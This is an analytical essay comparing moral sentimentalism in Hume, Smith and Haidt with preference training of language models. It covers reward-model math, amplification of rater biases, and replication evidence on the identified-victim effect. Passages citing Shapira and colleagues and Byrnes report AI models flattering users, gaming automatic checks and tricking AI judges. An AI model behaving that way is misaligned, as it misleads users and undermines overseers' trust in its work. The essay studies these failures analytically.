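# Does Learning from Human Approval Reproduce the Failures of Moral Sentimentalism?

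## Sentimentalist ethics and training from human preferences

Moral sentimentalism is a family of views that moral judgments rest on, or express, feelings of approval and disapproval. The Scottish philosophers David Hume (1711–1776) and Adam Smith (1723–1790) gave it its classic form, arguing against the rationalists that reason alone cannot tell right from wrong. Critics reply that feelings are a poor basis for morality. People feel more for those near to them than for strangers, and more for one victim they can picture than for a thousand they cannot. Disgust can lead them to judge a harmless act more harshly. People who depend on the approval of others may also learn to act in ways meant to win it.

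Preference training is a way of shaping language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they choose. Since this process also relies on approval, the old objections to sentimentalism might apply to the models it produces. Whether they do depends partly on what the sentimentalists claimed, which was more guarded than the objections suggest, and partly on how training uses a person's choice between two answers.

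### Hume on sympathy and its correction

Hume's case against reason as the source of morality starts from the fact that morals move people to act. *Reasonable preferences*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Moore and Gottlieb, summarizes the argument as follows. Reason settles what is true or false, but no such finding moves anyone by itself, so morals must draw on the passions. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume adds that someone who looks for the vice in a wilful murder will find motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice, until he looks into himself and finds a sentiment of disapproval. Hume also argues that the wrong cannot lie in the relation between the parties. A sapling that overtops and kills its parent oak stands in the same relation to it as a parricide does to his father, yet nobody blames the sapling. He concludes that morality is "more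 properly felt than judg'd of".

Hume counts a dislike as moral only when it comes from considering a character in general, apart from one's own interest. We may esteem an enemy's courage even though it works against us, but Hume grants that people often confuse moral feelings with self-interested ones.

For Hume, moral feeling comes from sympathy, the passing of feelings from one mind to another. In *Of the love of fame*, he breaks this process into steps. An observer notices the outward signs of a passion, in a face or a tone of voice, and forms an idea of the passion. The idea then grows livelier until it becomes the passion itself. This liveliness comes from the observer's awareness of himself, which is always vivid and lends some of its vividness to whatever he connects with himself. Sympathy is stronger when the connection is closer, whether through likeness of character, country or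 language, or through physical nearness, kinship or acquaintance.

On this account, partiality is part of the mechanism. Hume's theory would predict what psychologists now call parochial empathy, a stronger feeling for members of one's own group or for people near or similar to oneself. He also anticipated something like the identified-victim effect, the tendency to give more to one described person than to an unnamed or statistical group in the same need. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he wrote that the imagination responds more to the particular than to the general, and that sentiments are hard to arouse when their objects are indefinite. His later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) compares virtue in an old history or a remote newspaper to a fixed star, which gives the senses neither light nor heat. Hume adds that an eloquent account of the same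 case makes it feel close and moves the reader immediately.

Hume himself raised an objection that looks fatal to his theory. We sympathize more with our countrymen than with foreigners, yet an English reader approves of the same qualities as much in China as in England. According to the objection, esteem cannot come from sympathy if it stays the same when sympathy varies.

Hume's answer is the general point of view, a shared standpoint from which people correct sympathies that favour those near to them. He derives it from the needs of conversation. People's positions differ, and each person's position changes as strangers become friends and interests shift. If people judged characters only from their current positions, they would constantly contradict one another and their own earlier judgments. So they settle on "steady and general points of view" and judge from there. People make a similar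 correction for distance when they look at things. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody concludes that it has become less beautiful. Likewise, a master may feel more warmly towards his diligent servant than towards Marcus Brutus, whom he has only read about in a history book. He still does not consider the servant more praiseworthy, because he knows that Brutus would move him more if he were as close.

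From this standpoint, the judge sets aside his own interest and sympathises with the person whose character he is judging and with those who have dealings with that person. Their pleasures and pains affect him less than his own would, but they look the same to every spectator, which is why people can agree about them. In *Conclusion*, the last section of the second *Enquiry*, Hume finds the same requirement in the meaning of moral words. A man who calls another his enemy or rival speaks the language of self-love, but if he calls him vicious or depraved, he expects his whole audience to agree and must therefore choose a point of view that he shares with them.

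Hume acknowledges that this correction is limited. He says experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, "or at least" our language where the sentiments will not change. Our passions seldom follow the corrected judgment completely, and people rarely love what is distant and brings them no benefit. Someone may dislike a house because its plan is inconvenient for the owner, yet refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. In the second *Enquiry*, Hume partly defends this bias. He thinks it wise of nature to let private attachments usually prevail over universal concern, since affections without a limited object would be wasted, but he holds that the general standard of vice and virtue must be impartial.

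For Hume, it is not a mistake for a mother to feel more for her own child than for a stranger's. The failure occurs when someone lets their own position affect a moral judgment that claims to be general, as when a judge declares the same cruelty less wicked because the victim was a foreigner.

Rationalists and sentimentalists also disagree about what corrects our moral feelings. A rationalist will say that we tacitly rely on reason when we discount a feeling because of our own position. Hume replies that the "reason" opposing passion in such cases is itself a calm passion, founded on a distant view. Even someone who doubts this reply can accept that uncorrected sympathy supplies the feeling and that reflection on one's own position adjusts the verdict.

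### Smith's impartial spectator

Smith, Hume's friend, kept the word sympathy but changed the mechanism. He argues in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that we have no direct experience of what other people feel. Even if our own brother is on the rack, we cannot perceive what he suffers through our senses, and we can form an idea of it only by imagining ourselves in his place. Sympathy therefore depends more on the situation than on the visible passion. A stranger's fury tends to set us against him until we learn what provoked it. We can also feel on someone's behalf what he does not feel himself, as when we pity a man who has lost his reason, though he may be laughing and singing.

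In Smith's account, a spectator approves or disapproves of another person's feeling by imagining himself in that person's situation and comparing what he would feel there with what the other person actually feels. If the two match, he finds the feeling proper. If a man's grief goes beyond anything the spectator can share, he finds it excessive. Smith accepts that each person therefore judges everyone else's sentiments by his own. Nothing in the theory so far would restrain a prejudiced spectator.

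Smith introduces this restraint in the third part of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, where he turns to how people judge themselves. He argues that someone who grew up alone could no more think about the merit of his own conduct than about the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror. Someone raised in society has a mirror in other people. He sees that they approve of some of his passions and recoil from others, wonders how he looks to them, and learns to examine himself through their eyes. Eventually he divides himself, as it were, into two persons, one who acts and one who judges. The judge is the impartial spectator, an imagined, informed and disinterested observer whose sympathy sets the standard of right conduct.

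It matters that the spectator is informed, because actual onlookers praise and blame on partial knowledge. Someone who knows what he did, and why, can ask how they would regard him if they knew it too. Smith compares this to appealing to a higher court. Other people judge first, by giving praise or blame, and a person can appeal their verdict to his conscience, which considers whether he deserves praise. Smith accepts that conscience can also fail. When everyone around us loudly condemns us, the spectator within gives his opinion "with fear and hesitation", and sometimes gives way.

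Smith relied on the same judge to correct the partiality that troubled Hume. Our own concerns seem larger to us than other people's, much as nearby objects look larger to the eye. AdamSmithWorks' *TMS Reading Guide* highlights Smith's example of a man who is more troubled to hear that he will lose his little finger in the morning than to hear of a terrible earthquake on the other side of the world. Smith holds that the man can see his own concerns in their proper size, and compare them rightly with other people's, only by consulting the judge within.

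Hume and Smith both think that the approval people happen to give needs correcting. Hume asks for approval from a standpoint anyone could share, and Smith for the approval of someone who also knows the facts and has no stake in them. Both already held that uncorrected sympathy is partial, so pointing this out does not damage their position. A critic would have to show that the correction does not work, or that it is not really a matter of sentiment.

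### Haidt's psychological theory

Much of the current interest in sentiment-based accounts of morality comes from psychology, particularly Jonathan Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). Haidt argued against a tradition that held that children and adults reach moral judgments by reasoning. On his homepage, he describes the article as an effort to link research from the 1990s with older ideas, including Hume's, about the primacy of feeling. His theory, social intuitionism, holds that quick, emotional intuitions cause most moral judgments and that reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards. He defines a moral intuition as the sudden appearance of a moral judgment in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad and no awareness of having weighed evidence or inferred anything.

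The model has six links, which a slightly extended version of one of Haidt's examples illustrates. A friend tells you how Robert mistreated her, and you immediately sense that he behaved badly (the intuitive judgment link). If somebody asks why, you look for arguments that support the verdict you already hold (post hoc reasoning). You put those arguments to a third person, and if you persuade her, it is because they trigger a new intuition in her (reasoned persuasion). Your friend's condemnation had also been pulling you towards agreement before anyone offered an argument (social persuasion). Haidt adds two links that he expects to operate less often. You might override a weak intuition by logic alone (reasoned judgment), or you might imagine yourself in Robert's position and have a different intuition (private reflection).

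Hume and Smith recommend something close to imagining oneself in another's place, which Haidt counts among the rarer links in his model of moral judgment. He thinks people seldom question their own intuitions in private and change their minds through reasoning mainly when they discuss things with others. If he is right, people take up the general point of view more because friends and opponents force them to than out of private habit.

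Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact, since much of his evidence came from outside the study of morals. His best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, in which people hold to a moral judgment while admitting that they have no reason for it. Haidt meant the model to describe how people make moral judgments, not how they should, and he cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron showing that following moral intuitions often leads to poor or even disastrous results in public policy.

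Hume and Smith explain both what moral judgment is and what corrects it, so they can call some judgments mistaken. Haidt's theory, by contrast, is psychological and sets no standard of right. It may explain why a person condemns a harmless act out of disgust, but anyone who wants to call that condemnation an error needs a standard from elsewhere.

### How preference training works

Preference training comes after two earlier stages. In the first, developers train a language model only to predict text, using a very large body of human writing. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, since both occur in the texts it learned from. Human writing is also full of pity, loyalty, disgust and flattery, and a model that predicts it well has to reproduce those patterns where they fit the context.

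The developer next gathers prompts together with good answers, written by people or by another model, and trains the base model to predict those answers. The result responds like an assistant. But someone or something must first produce the good answers, and for many requests people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, Lambert asks two assistants for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and prints both results. One can check a model's reply to "Who is the president of the United States?" against the right answer, but the poems have no right answer, so one can only ask people which they like better.

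Raters, the people who compare or score model answers to produce training data, read a prompt with two answers and mark the better one, usually under written guidelines from the developer. Many of the comparisons concern code, recipes, summaries and travel plans rather than morals, and a rater's verdict on an answer about charity or loyalty goes into the same training data as the rest.

Raters cannot read everything a model will ever write, so the developer builds a substitute for them. A reward model is a model that scores answers, fitted to predict which of two answers a rater will prefer. Developers generally start it from an existing language model, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, and alter it so that it puts out one number for each answer. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is a formula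 that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as rA increases relative to rB. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction.

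If 60% of raters prefer A to B, solving the formula for the reward gap gives rA − rB = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A 90% majority would give a gap of about 2.2. Training finds the gap by adjusting the reward model to reduce its average loss. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. With 60% of raters preferring A, the average loss is about 0.693 when the gap is zero, falls to its minimum of about 0.673 at a gap of 0.41, and rises to about 0.93 at a gap of 2.

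Reducing preferences to that number loses information. A gap of 0.41 fits a population in which six people in ten firmly prefer A and the other four firmly prefer B equally as well as one in which everybody wavers. It also doesn't show whether the majority liked A for its accuracy, warmth or length. Lambert adds that raters' preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row, though the method treats each choice as independent. He also draws on Hume, by way of economics, for the point that a record of what people chose is an "is", from which no "ought" follows without further argument.

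In the last step the language model writes answers to a great many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to run freely, this would push the model towards odd texts that happen to score well and that no rater would want, because the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is normally the one that came out of the example-answer stage. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus λ times the distance between the two models, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The ideal solution, which Christian and colleagues set out with β in place of 1/λ, is

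new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

where the sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Real training runs only approximate it.

The effect of the same 60% majority depends on the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives only answers A and B, each half of the time, then with λ = 1 the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With λ = 0.2 it gives A about 88% of the time, and with λ = 0.1 about 98%. When the penalty is weak, a mild preference among raters can thus lead the model to give the same answer almost every time.

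The old probability matters as much. If the starting model gave A only one time in ten, then with λ = 0.2 the trained model would still give it only about 46% of the time, even though the raters prefer it. Where the reward model scores two answers equally, training leaves the odds between them unchanged, so any partiality in the starting model's odds remains.

Two variants are common. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. In training from AI feedback, a language model replaces the human raters and compares answers using principles written by the developer. Developers of current models also add reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and code, so human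 approval is one of several influences on the finished assistant.

### The question in two parts

Researchers can test a chat-tuned model, meaning a base model trained further to act as an assistant, for the failures of sentimentalism without knowing its training history. They can check whether it recommends a larger gift for one named child than for a group of children in the same need, or expresses no more concern as the number of people affected grows, which psychologists call scope neglect. They can also check whether it favours one nation's victims over another's, bases a verdict on disgust, or tells users what they would like to hear. By Hume's standard, these influences count as failures when they change a judgment that ought to look the same from every position.

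A positive result on the first question doesn't establish that approval training caused the failures, as the formula for the trained model shows. A bias in the finished assistant may have come from the raters through the reward model, or the starting model may have already learned it from human text or from the example answers. Reward models also keep some of the value leanings of the language models they are built from, as Christian and colleagues found, which makes the source of a bias harder to trace. To attribute a failure to approval, one has to show that it appears or grows when preference training begins, or that raters and reward models favour the answers that display it.

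## The theoretical case for and against the comparison

One argument for expecting the failures of sentiment in language models rests only on how preference training works. Raters' approval is partly a matter of feeling. The reward model is trained on which answers they chose, but not on their reasons. Optimisation then turns a modest tendency in their choices into a nearly uniform one in the model's answers. If all of this holds, and raters tend to prefer answers that favour some people over others, the trained model should be more partial than the raters.

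### From a feeling to a score

Developers rely on raters partly because people can often tell which answer is better even when they can't say why. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic on why RLHF seems especially useful for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training with a reward model.) Such intuitions are close to what Haidt means by moral intuitions. If Haidt is right, a rater comparing two answers about loyalty or charity will mostly report intuitions of this kind. Feeling matters much less when the rater is checking a date or a line of code.

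The data don't record a rater's reasons, so they don't show whether he corrected his feelings as Hume's judge does. The reward model learns from the corrected choice if he did so before choosing, but nothing later in the process prompts him to if he didn't. Haidt expects people to change their minds mainly when others challenge them, and a rater who works through comparisons by himself is seldom challenged.

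### How a mild lean becomes a habit

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, exp(rA − rB) equals the raters' odds in favour of A. At the optimum of preference training, the trained model's odds therefore equal the starting model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/λ, where λ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

A 60/40 split among raters means odds of 1.5 to 1. With equal starting odds and λ = 0.1, this becomes 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the favoured answer 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the same relation for training with a reward model and for direct preference optimisation. According to the paper, developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1. Other splits give the following results, also with equal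 starting odds.

| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, λ = 1 | Model gives A, λ = 0.1 | Model gives A, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With no penalty at all, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, the optimum is to give the highest-scoring answer every time.

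Suppose that 60% of raters prefer an answer that sends a donation to one described child, and 40% prefer an answer that sends it to a fund for many children in the same need. The trained model would almost never recommend the fund, despite its 40% support. If 60% of raters preferred the fund instead, training would cut the one-child answer from half of the model's replies to about 2%. Because sharpening favours whichever answer the majority prefers, the argument from structure needs the further premise that most raters lean towards the partial answer, which only evidence about people can establish.

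Sharpening can also remove mistakes. In the Anthropic preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of this to random error. Where disagreement is only random error, exaggerating the majority's preference works like a majority vote. It limits the effect of a rater who chose badly because he was tired or in a foul mood, but it doesn't correct a mood or bias that most raters share.

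Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when optimisation makes a trait more common. Their main case is agreement with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any trait one can score. They divide all the answers the starting model might give to a request into those with the trait and those without, then average exp(r/λ), where r is the reward, over each group. The trait becomes more common if and only if its group has the higher average. They conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias but cannot create one, so the source must lie in the learned reward.

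When optimisation is weak, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups. When it is strong, a few very high scores can determine the result. Imagine that half of a model's answers about charity are impartial and all score 1. The other half focus on a single victim, and nine in ten of these score 0, but one in ten is so moving that it scores 2. The impartial answers have the higher average, 1 compared with 0.2. With λ = 1, training reduces the single-victim answers from 50% to about 38%. With λ = 0.1, it raises them to more than 99.9%, nearly all of them the moving kind. Raters who usually prefer impartial advice could therefore produce a partial model if they respond strongly enough to the occasional moving answer.

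The 58 to 1 figure depends on training reaching the optimum and on the reward model reproducing the raters' preferences exactly, although a reward model has to generalize from a limited set of comparisons to answers nobody has rated. It also depends on the two answers not differing in reward for any other reason. If the partial answer gains 0.41 in reward for its warmth but loses 0.5 for a factual error, then with λ = 0.1 the model gives it only about 29% of the time.

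Equal starting odds matter too, because amplification almost disappears when the starting model is already confident, as Shapira and colleagues point out. How confident it must be depends on the strength of optimisation. At 58 to 1, a trait that appears in one answer in a thousand would still rise to about 5%, while one in ten thousand would stay below 1%. A lopsided starting model can also outweigh the raters' preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and reports it in two small models. If the starting model gives an answer 1% of the time and 60% of raters prefer it, training with λ = 1 raises it only to about 1.5%. A strong partiality learned from human text could therefore persist even if raters dislike it.

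Learning from approval also doesn't have to sharpen preferences. Slocum and colleagues split the usual penalty into two parts, one to keep the model close to its starting point and one to keep its answers varied. At one setting, the model's odds match the raters' odds, weighted by the starting model. In practice, they got the best results between that setting and ordinary training, because answers got worse as variety increased. The 98% habit thus depends on how developers usually set up the optimisation, and another method could learn from the same approvals without it.

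### What raters judge, and from where

Hume and Smith wrote about how people judge one another's characters and actions, whereas a rater judges two pieces of writing. Nobody suffers in front of him, and the only conduct he has to assess is an assistant's in giving advice. He may prefer an answer because it is clearer or shorter, without considering the people it mentions. Most comparisons also lack the faces and tones of voice from which sympathy starts in Hume's account. These differences weaken the case for expecting raters' group loyalties to affect everything they approve. They do less to weaken the case for expecting an identified-victim effect, because Hume also thought that an eloquent account could make a distant case feel near. An answer that describes one victim well can do this more easily than one that gives the number of dead.

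Raters are also usually strangers to the people involved, as an impartial spectator should be. If a user describes a quarrel with her sister, the rater has no reason to side with either of them. But some raters take part in the conversations they rate. Coyne reports that Anthropic, in its 2022 work, chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues. A rater who has just argued for a view and then compares two replies to it has an interest in the one that agrees with him.

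Someone who knows neither sister may still share a country or a religion with one of them. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023) lists as a standard objection to Smith that the spectator will carry the biases of its society. Combining the judgments of many raters helps if they come from different places, because their local loyalties offset one another. This has part of the effect that Hume attributed to conversation, which pushes people with different attachments towards a common standpoint. But if the raters all come from one country, their preference for that country remains.

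The pipeline does worse at keeping its judges informed. Smith's spectator knows what happened and why, but a rater has only the user's side of the story and may be unable to check the answer, so he can only approve of what looks right to him. Smith wanted people to discount this kind of ignorant praise, but the reward model is trained on it without any discount.

A further objection is that a model may copy raters' verdicts without having any feelings of its own. That would rule out some causes of bad judgment. A foul smell, for example, could disgust a person filling in a questionnaire but not such a model. The model's verdicts could still be partial, however. If raters consistently favour their compatriots, a model that reproduces their choices will do the same.

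### Guidelines and constitutions as general rules

In *Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith argues that people need general rules of conduct as well as an imagined spectator. In the heat of a passion they only glimpse how others see them, and afterwards they would rather not think about it. They form the rules by seeing an action that shocks them, hearing everyone around them condemn it, and resolving never to do anything like it. Smith thought that judgments of particular cases come before the rules, since the first man to witness a treacherous murder needed no rule to find it horrible.

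Once people have a rule, they can use it to restrain their own feelings. In Smith's example, an enraged man might think his enemy's death is small compensation for what may have been a slight provocation. He holds back because he has learned from other people's conduct how horrible such revenge appears. Rules also restrain moods, since without the rules of civility, someone in a bad temper might treat a visiting friend coldly.

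Like Smith's rules, a reward model generalises from many particular approvals to cases that nobody has judged. Smith's angry man can also use a rule to restrain what he feels at that moment. A reward model cannot restrain the feelings behind the approvals it learns from, because it gives high scores to whatever the raters tended to choose.

Written guidelines come closer to what Smith had in mind, since a rater can read them before choosing and follow them even when he likes another answer more. Whether they correct a bias depends on what they cover. Coyne quotes instructions from the AI company OpenAI that tell raters to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and rules from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind against threatening statements and financial advice. A rater could follow all of these and still favour his own country's flood victims. A guideline in the spirit of Hume's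 correction would tell raters to swap the nationalities in the story and check whether they still preferred the same answer.

In constitutional AI, a language model replaces the raters and applies written principles. The rule therefore comes before the judgment, whereas Smith thought morality arose in the opposite order. The judging model is more like a person brought up on rules that earlier generations worked out. Smith describes such a person, a man too cold by nature to feel much gratitude towards someone who has helped him greatly. Because he has had a good education, he still visits his benefactor, speaks of him with respect and returns his help when he can. Smith does not consider this hypocrisy, and he thinks most people can behave decently only in this way, though such a man will miss small kindnesses that real affection would have suggested. On Smith's account, then, a judge without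 feeling can still act well if it has good rules and applies them properly.

Ensuring that a model applies a constitution's principles properly is harder. Coyne observes that the principles reflect the designers' preferences, but that a model deciding whether an answer fits them relies on meanings and intuitions from the text it first learned to predict. That text may contain the bias a principle is meant to correct. A model told to show equal concern for everyone might still write more about a nearby tragedy than a distant one, because human writers do.

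Il Foglio's *What if AI didn’t want to destroy us* (2026) draws on Smith to defend these methods. The article concedes that a system trained on recorded approval learns to be praised rather than praiseworthy. But it argues that Smith's spectator also grows out of the desire for praise and gradually becomes independent of it, so a model that evaluates itself against principles is moving in the same direction. Smith's text only partly supports this. He denies that the love of praiseworthiness comes entirely from the love of praise. He thinks nature gave people both, because a desire for approval alone would have made them want only to appear fit for society. On his view, a training signal made only of approval would leave out the love of praiseworthiness, which had to be there from the start.

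Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator*, an essay about people who hand over their moral decisions to AI, argues that the spectator works only through a person's own effort to imagine how others see him. Applied to training, this counts against the ordinary reward model, which judges from outside. Self-evaluation moves the judgment inside the model, but that would answer the objection only if comparing an answer with a written principle were enough like imagining another person's view. Smith's account of rules suggests that he regarded these as separate aids.

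### When a shared bias is an error

Suppose most raters prefer an answer that advises a donor to help flood victims at home rather than worse-off victims abroad. Whether the raters are mistaken depends on what role their choices are meant to play. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension model, raters stand in for the designers and apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI openly took this approach in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". When hiring raters, the company preferred those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. By this standard, the preference for victims at home is an error only if the designers reject it, in which case they can overrule the raters. If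 the designers share it, hiring for agreement will tend to select raters who share it too.

On the evidence model, raters provide information that the designers lack. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work under this model because the company mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. If the information concerns a moral fact, and distance in fact makes no moral difference, the raters are wrong and adding more of them does not help. Coyne appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority of independent judges becomes more reliable as their number grows, provided each is right more often than not. With 101 judges, the majority is right in about 98% of cases if each judge is right 60% of the time, but wrong in about 98% if a shared bias makes each judge right only 40% of the time.

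Raters' judgments may instead be evidence of what their community believes. In that case, a widely shared preference for victims at home is a correct finding, and filtering it out would be an error. The finding would be misleading only if the raters did not represent their community.

On the authority model, raters help decide how the system should behave because of who they are, just as a legislature can decide without proving itself right. Coyne thinks a random or representative group could have this authority if the developer agrees to be bound by it, but that a lone rater could not. The group's preference for victims at home would then be a decision, and calling it a bias would not overturn it, though Coyne allows that the group's discretion has limits. A critic could still object that the victims abroad had no representative in the group.

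A follower of Hume would not fit neatly into any of these. Hume recognised no moral facts apart from human sentiment, but he did not think a poll of people's present feelings settled moral questions. He would treat raters' choices as evidence of what people would approve from the general point of view, and as poor evidence where the raters had not corrected for their own position. By that standard the preference for victims at home is an error, however many raters share it, if they offer it as a general judgment of whose need matters more.

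The roles also require raters to work differently. Anthropic ran a Slack channel where raters could discuss hard cases. Coyne counts this against the company's approach because discussion with the designers makes the raters' evidence less independent, though he grants that it may have been necessary. Haidt thinks people are most likely to revise an intuition in such conversations. Coyne recommends collecting judgments of style, fact, offensiveness and political controversy separately, with raters chosen for the role each requires. He leaves open whether confusion between the roles explains some of the bias and flattery in current models.

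### Approval as a human drive

Human beings also learn from approval, and most do not become mere flatterers. In *Social drives 2*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's motivational systems, explains this by proposing an innate "approval reward" that makes people feel good when others think well of them and bad when others think badly of them. Imagining the other person's reaction is enough to set it off, though more faintly. Byrnes suspects that people do this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing, and that this is why they take pride in following norms when nobody is watching. Firmly believing that nobody will find out doesn't remove the feeling at once, just as knowing that a giant spider is sealed in a box doesn't immediately calm someone sitting on the box. The theory is speculative, and Byrnes says that nobody has yet identified the groups of neurons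 it requires.

This drive is close to Smith's spectator but less impartial. The reward is strongest for the opinions of "friends and idols". For example, thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds' norms. Disapproval from an enemy or someone who seems unimportant may have no effect. Byrnes traces helpfulness and norm-following to this drive, but also sugar-coating, flattery and avoiding blame.

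Byrnes thinks that ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its outputs, has no equivalent to this human drive. The human reward responds to a person's thoughts about how he looks to others, while the usual artificial reward depends only on what the system does. Byrnes expects that if an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would learn to be noticed following them, but would take no pride in following them and have no reluctance to deceive. He accepts that language models behave in some ways as if they had the human drive, which he thinks is because they imitate people.

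In *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), Byrnes matches each kind of training to a characteristic failure. Imitating human text can produce any human vice. Training on human approval mainly produces flattery, though he says it can go wrong in other ways. Training with automatic checkers encourages a model to satisfy the letter of a test by any means, and training with AI judges encourages it to trick the judge. Byrnes relies on other people's reports of how models behave. As he understands it, developers now use mostly checkers and AI judges after the imitation stage.

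If Byrnes's scheme is right, partiality between groups and neglect of large numbers should come mostly from imitation, and training on human approval should add little except flattery. But the mathematics of preference training gives no reason for such a limit, since any trait that raters reward should become more common, whether it is praise for the user or a preference for compatriots. On both accounts, flattery should increase during preference training. If the base model already has some partiality, that should change little on Byrnes's scheme, but increase on the argument from structure wherever raters favour the partial answer.

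## What experiments on people show about the alleged failures

Preference training exaggerates whatever most raters favour, so the case against it depends on which biases people have. Psychologists have looked for most of the failures that critics attribute to sentimentalism, often in small groups of students. Other researchers have since repeated several of the best-known experiments with many more people, and some of the results did not replicate.

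### One named child

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the classic demonstration of the identified-victim effect. The researchers paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars each to fill in a survey about technology, then handed each person a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the figures.

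Another group first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. They gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 in response to the figures. The lesson made people consistent, but only by making them less generous to Rokia. In further experiments, printing the figures alongside Rokia's story also cut the average gift, from $2.38 to $1.43. People who had just done arithmetic problems gave her less than people who had written down their feelings about words such as "baby", but neither exercise changed what people gave to the statistical victims.

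Small and colleagues think nobody can say how much people should give, so the only fault is treating like cases differently. They also suspect that reflection would increase giving where people feel little sympathy to begin with, as they often do for foreigners. If reflection only dampened sympathy, Hume's correction would make people fairer but less caring. Small and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants decided which people with AIDS deserved subsidised drugs. When a second task kept them from thinking the decision through, participants of all political views favoured patients who were not to blame for their infection. Without the second task, self-described liberals treated patients equally whether or not they were to blame, but conservatives did not.

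People seemed to give more to help a victim who had already been chosen, even when they didn't know the victim's name or face. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) asked 234 people around Pittsburgh to donate to a charity that was building a house for a poor family. People gave $2.93 on average when they read in the letter that the charity had already picked the family from a list, and $2.33 when they read that it had not yet picked one. The difference barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

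Later evidence suggests that the effect is much weaker than these experiments implied, and perhaps absent. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, described in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024), pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments. It found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying victims and helping them, or a Cohen's d of about 0.10. (Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data; psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.) When the experimenters described a single victim, the correlation was 0.10, or a d of about 0.20. But the three largest samples, including one of 12,802 people, showed almost no effect.

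Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same experiments and found signs that researchers had tended to publish the positive results. After adjusting for this, they estimated the correlation at 0.002. They also ran a preregistered version of the Rokia experiment, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, and did not find the effect among about a thousand participants.

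Their participants made hypothetical donations, so the effect might still appear with real money, but other research offers little support for that. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that researchers at VU Amsterdam found in a working paper that the effect had also failed in field experiments. If the gap in donations between Rokia and the statistics was largely due to chance, there is also little reason to trust the finding that teaching people about it makes them callous.

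A sentimentalist can accept the effect, however large it is. Hume expected something like it and thought people should correct for it when they make moral judgments. The experiments also measure donations rather than moral judgments, and someone who gives Rokia three dollars may still think that her hunger matters no more than another child's.

### One victim or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, tested whether identifying victims matters only when there is a single victim. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight, who would die without a drug. The drug cost a total of 1.5 million shekels in both cases, and the money would save all eight children or none. Some students learned nothing more, while others also got each child's age, name and photograph.

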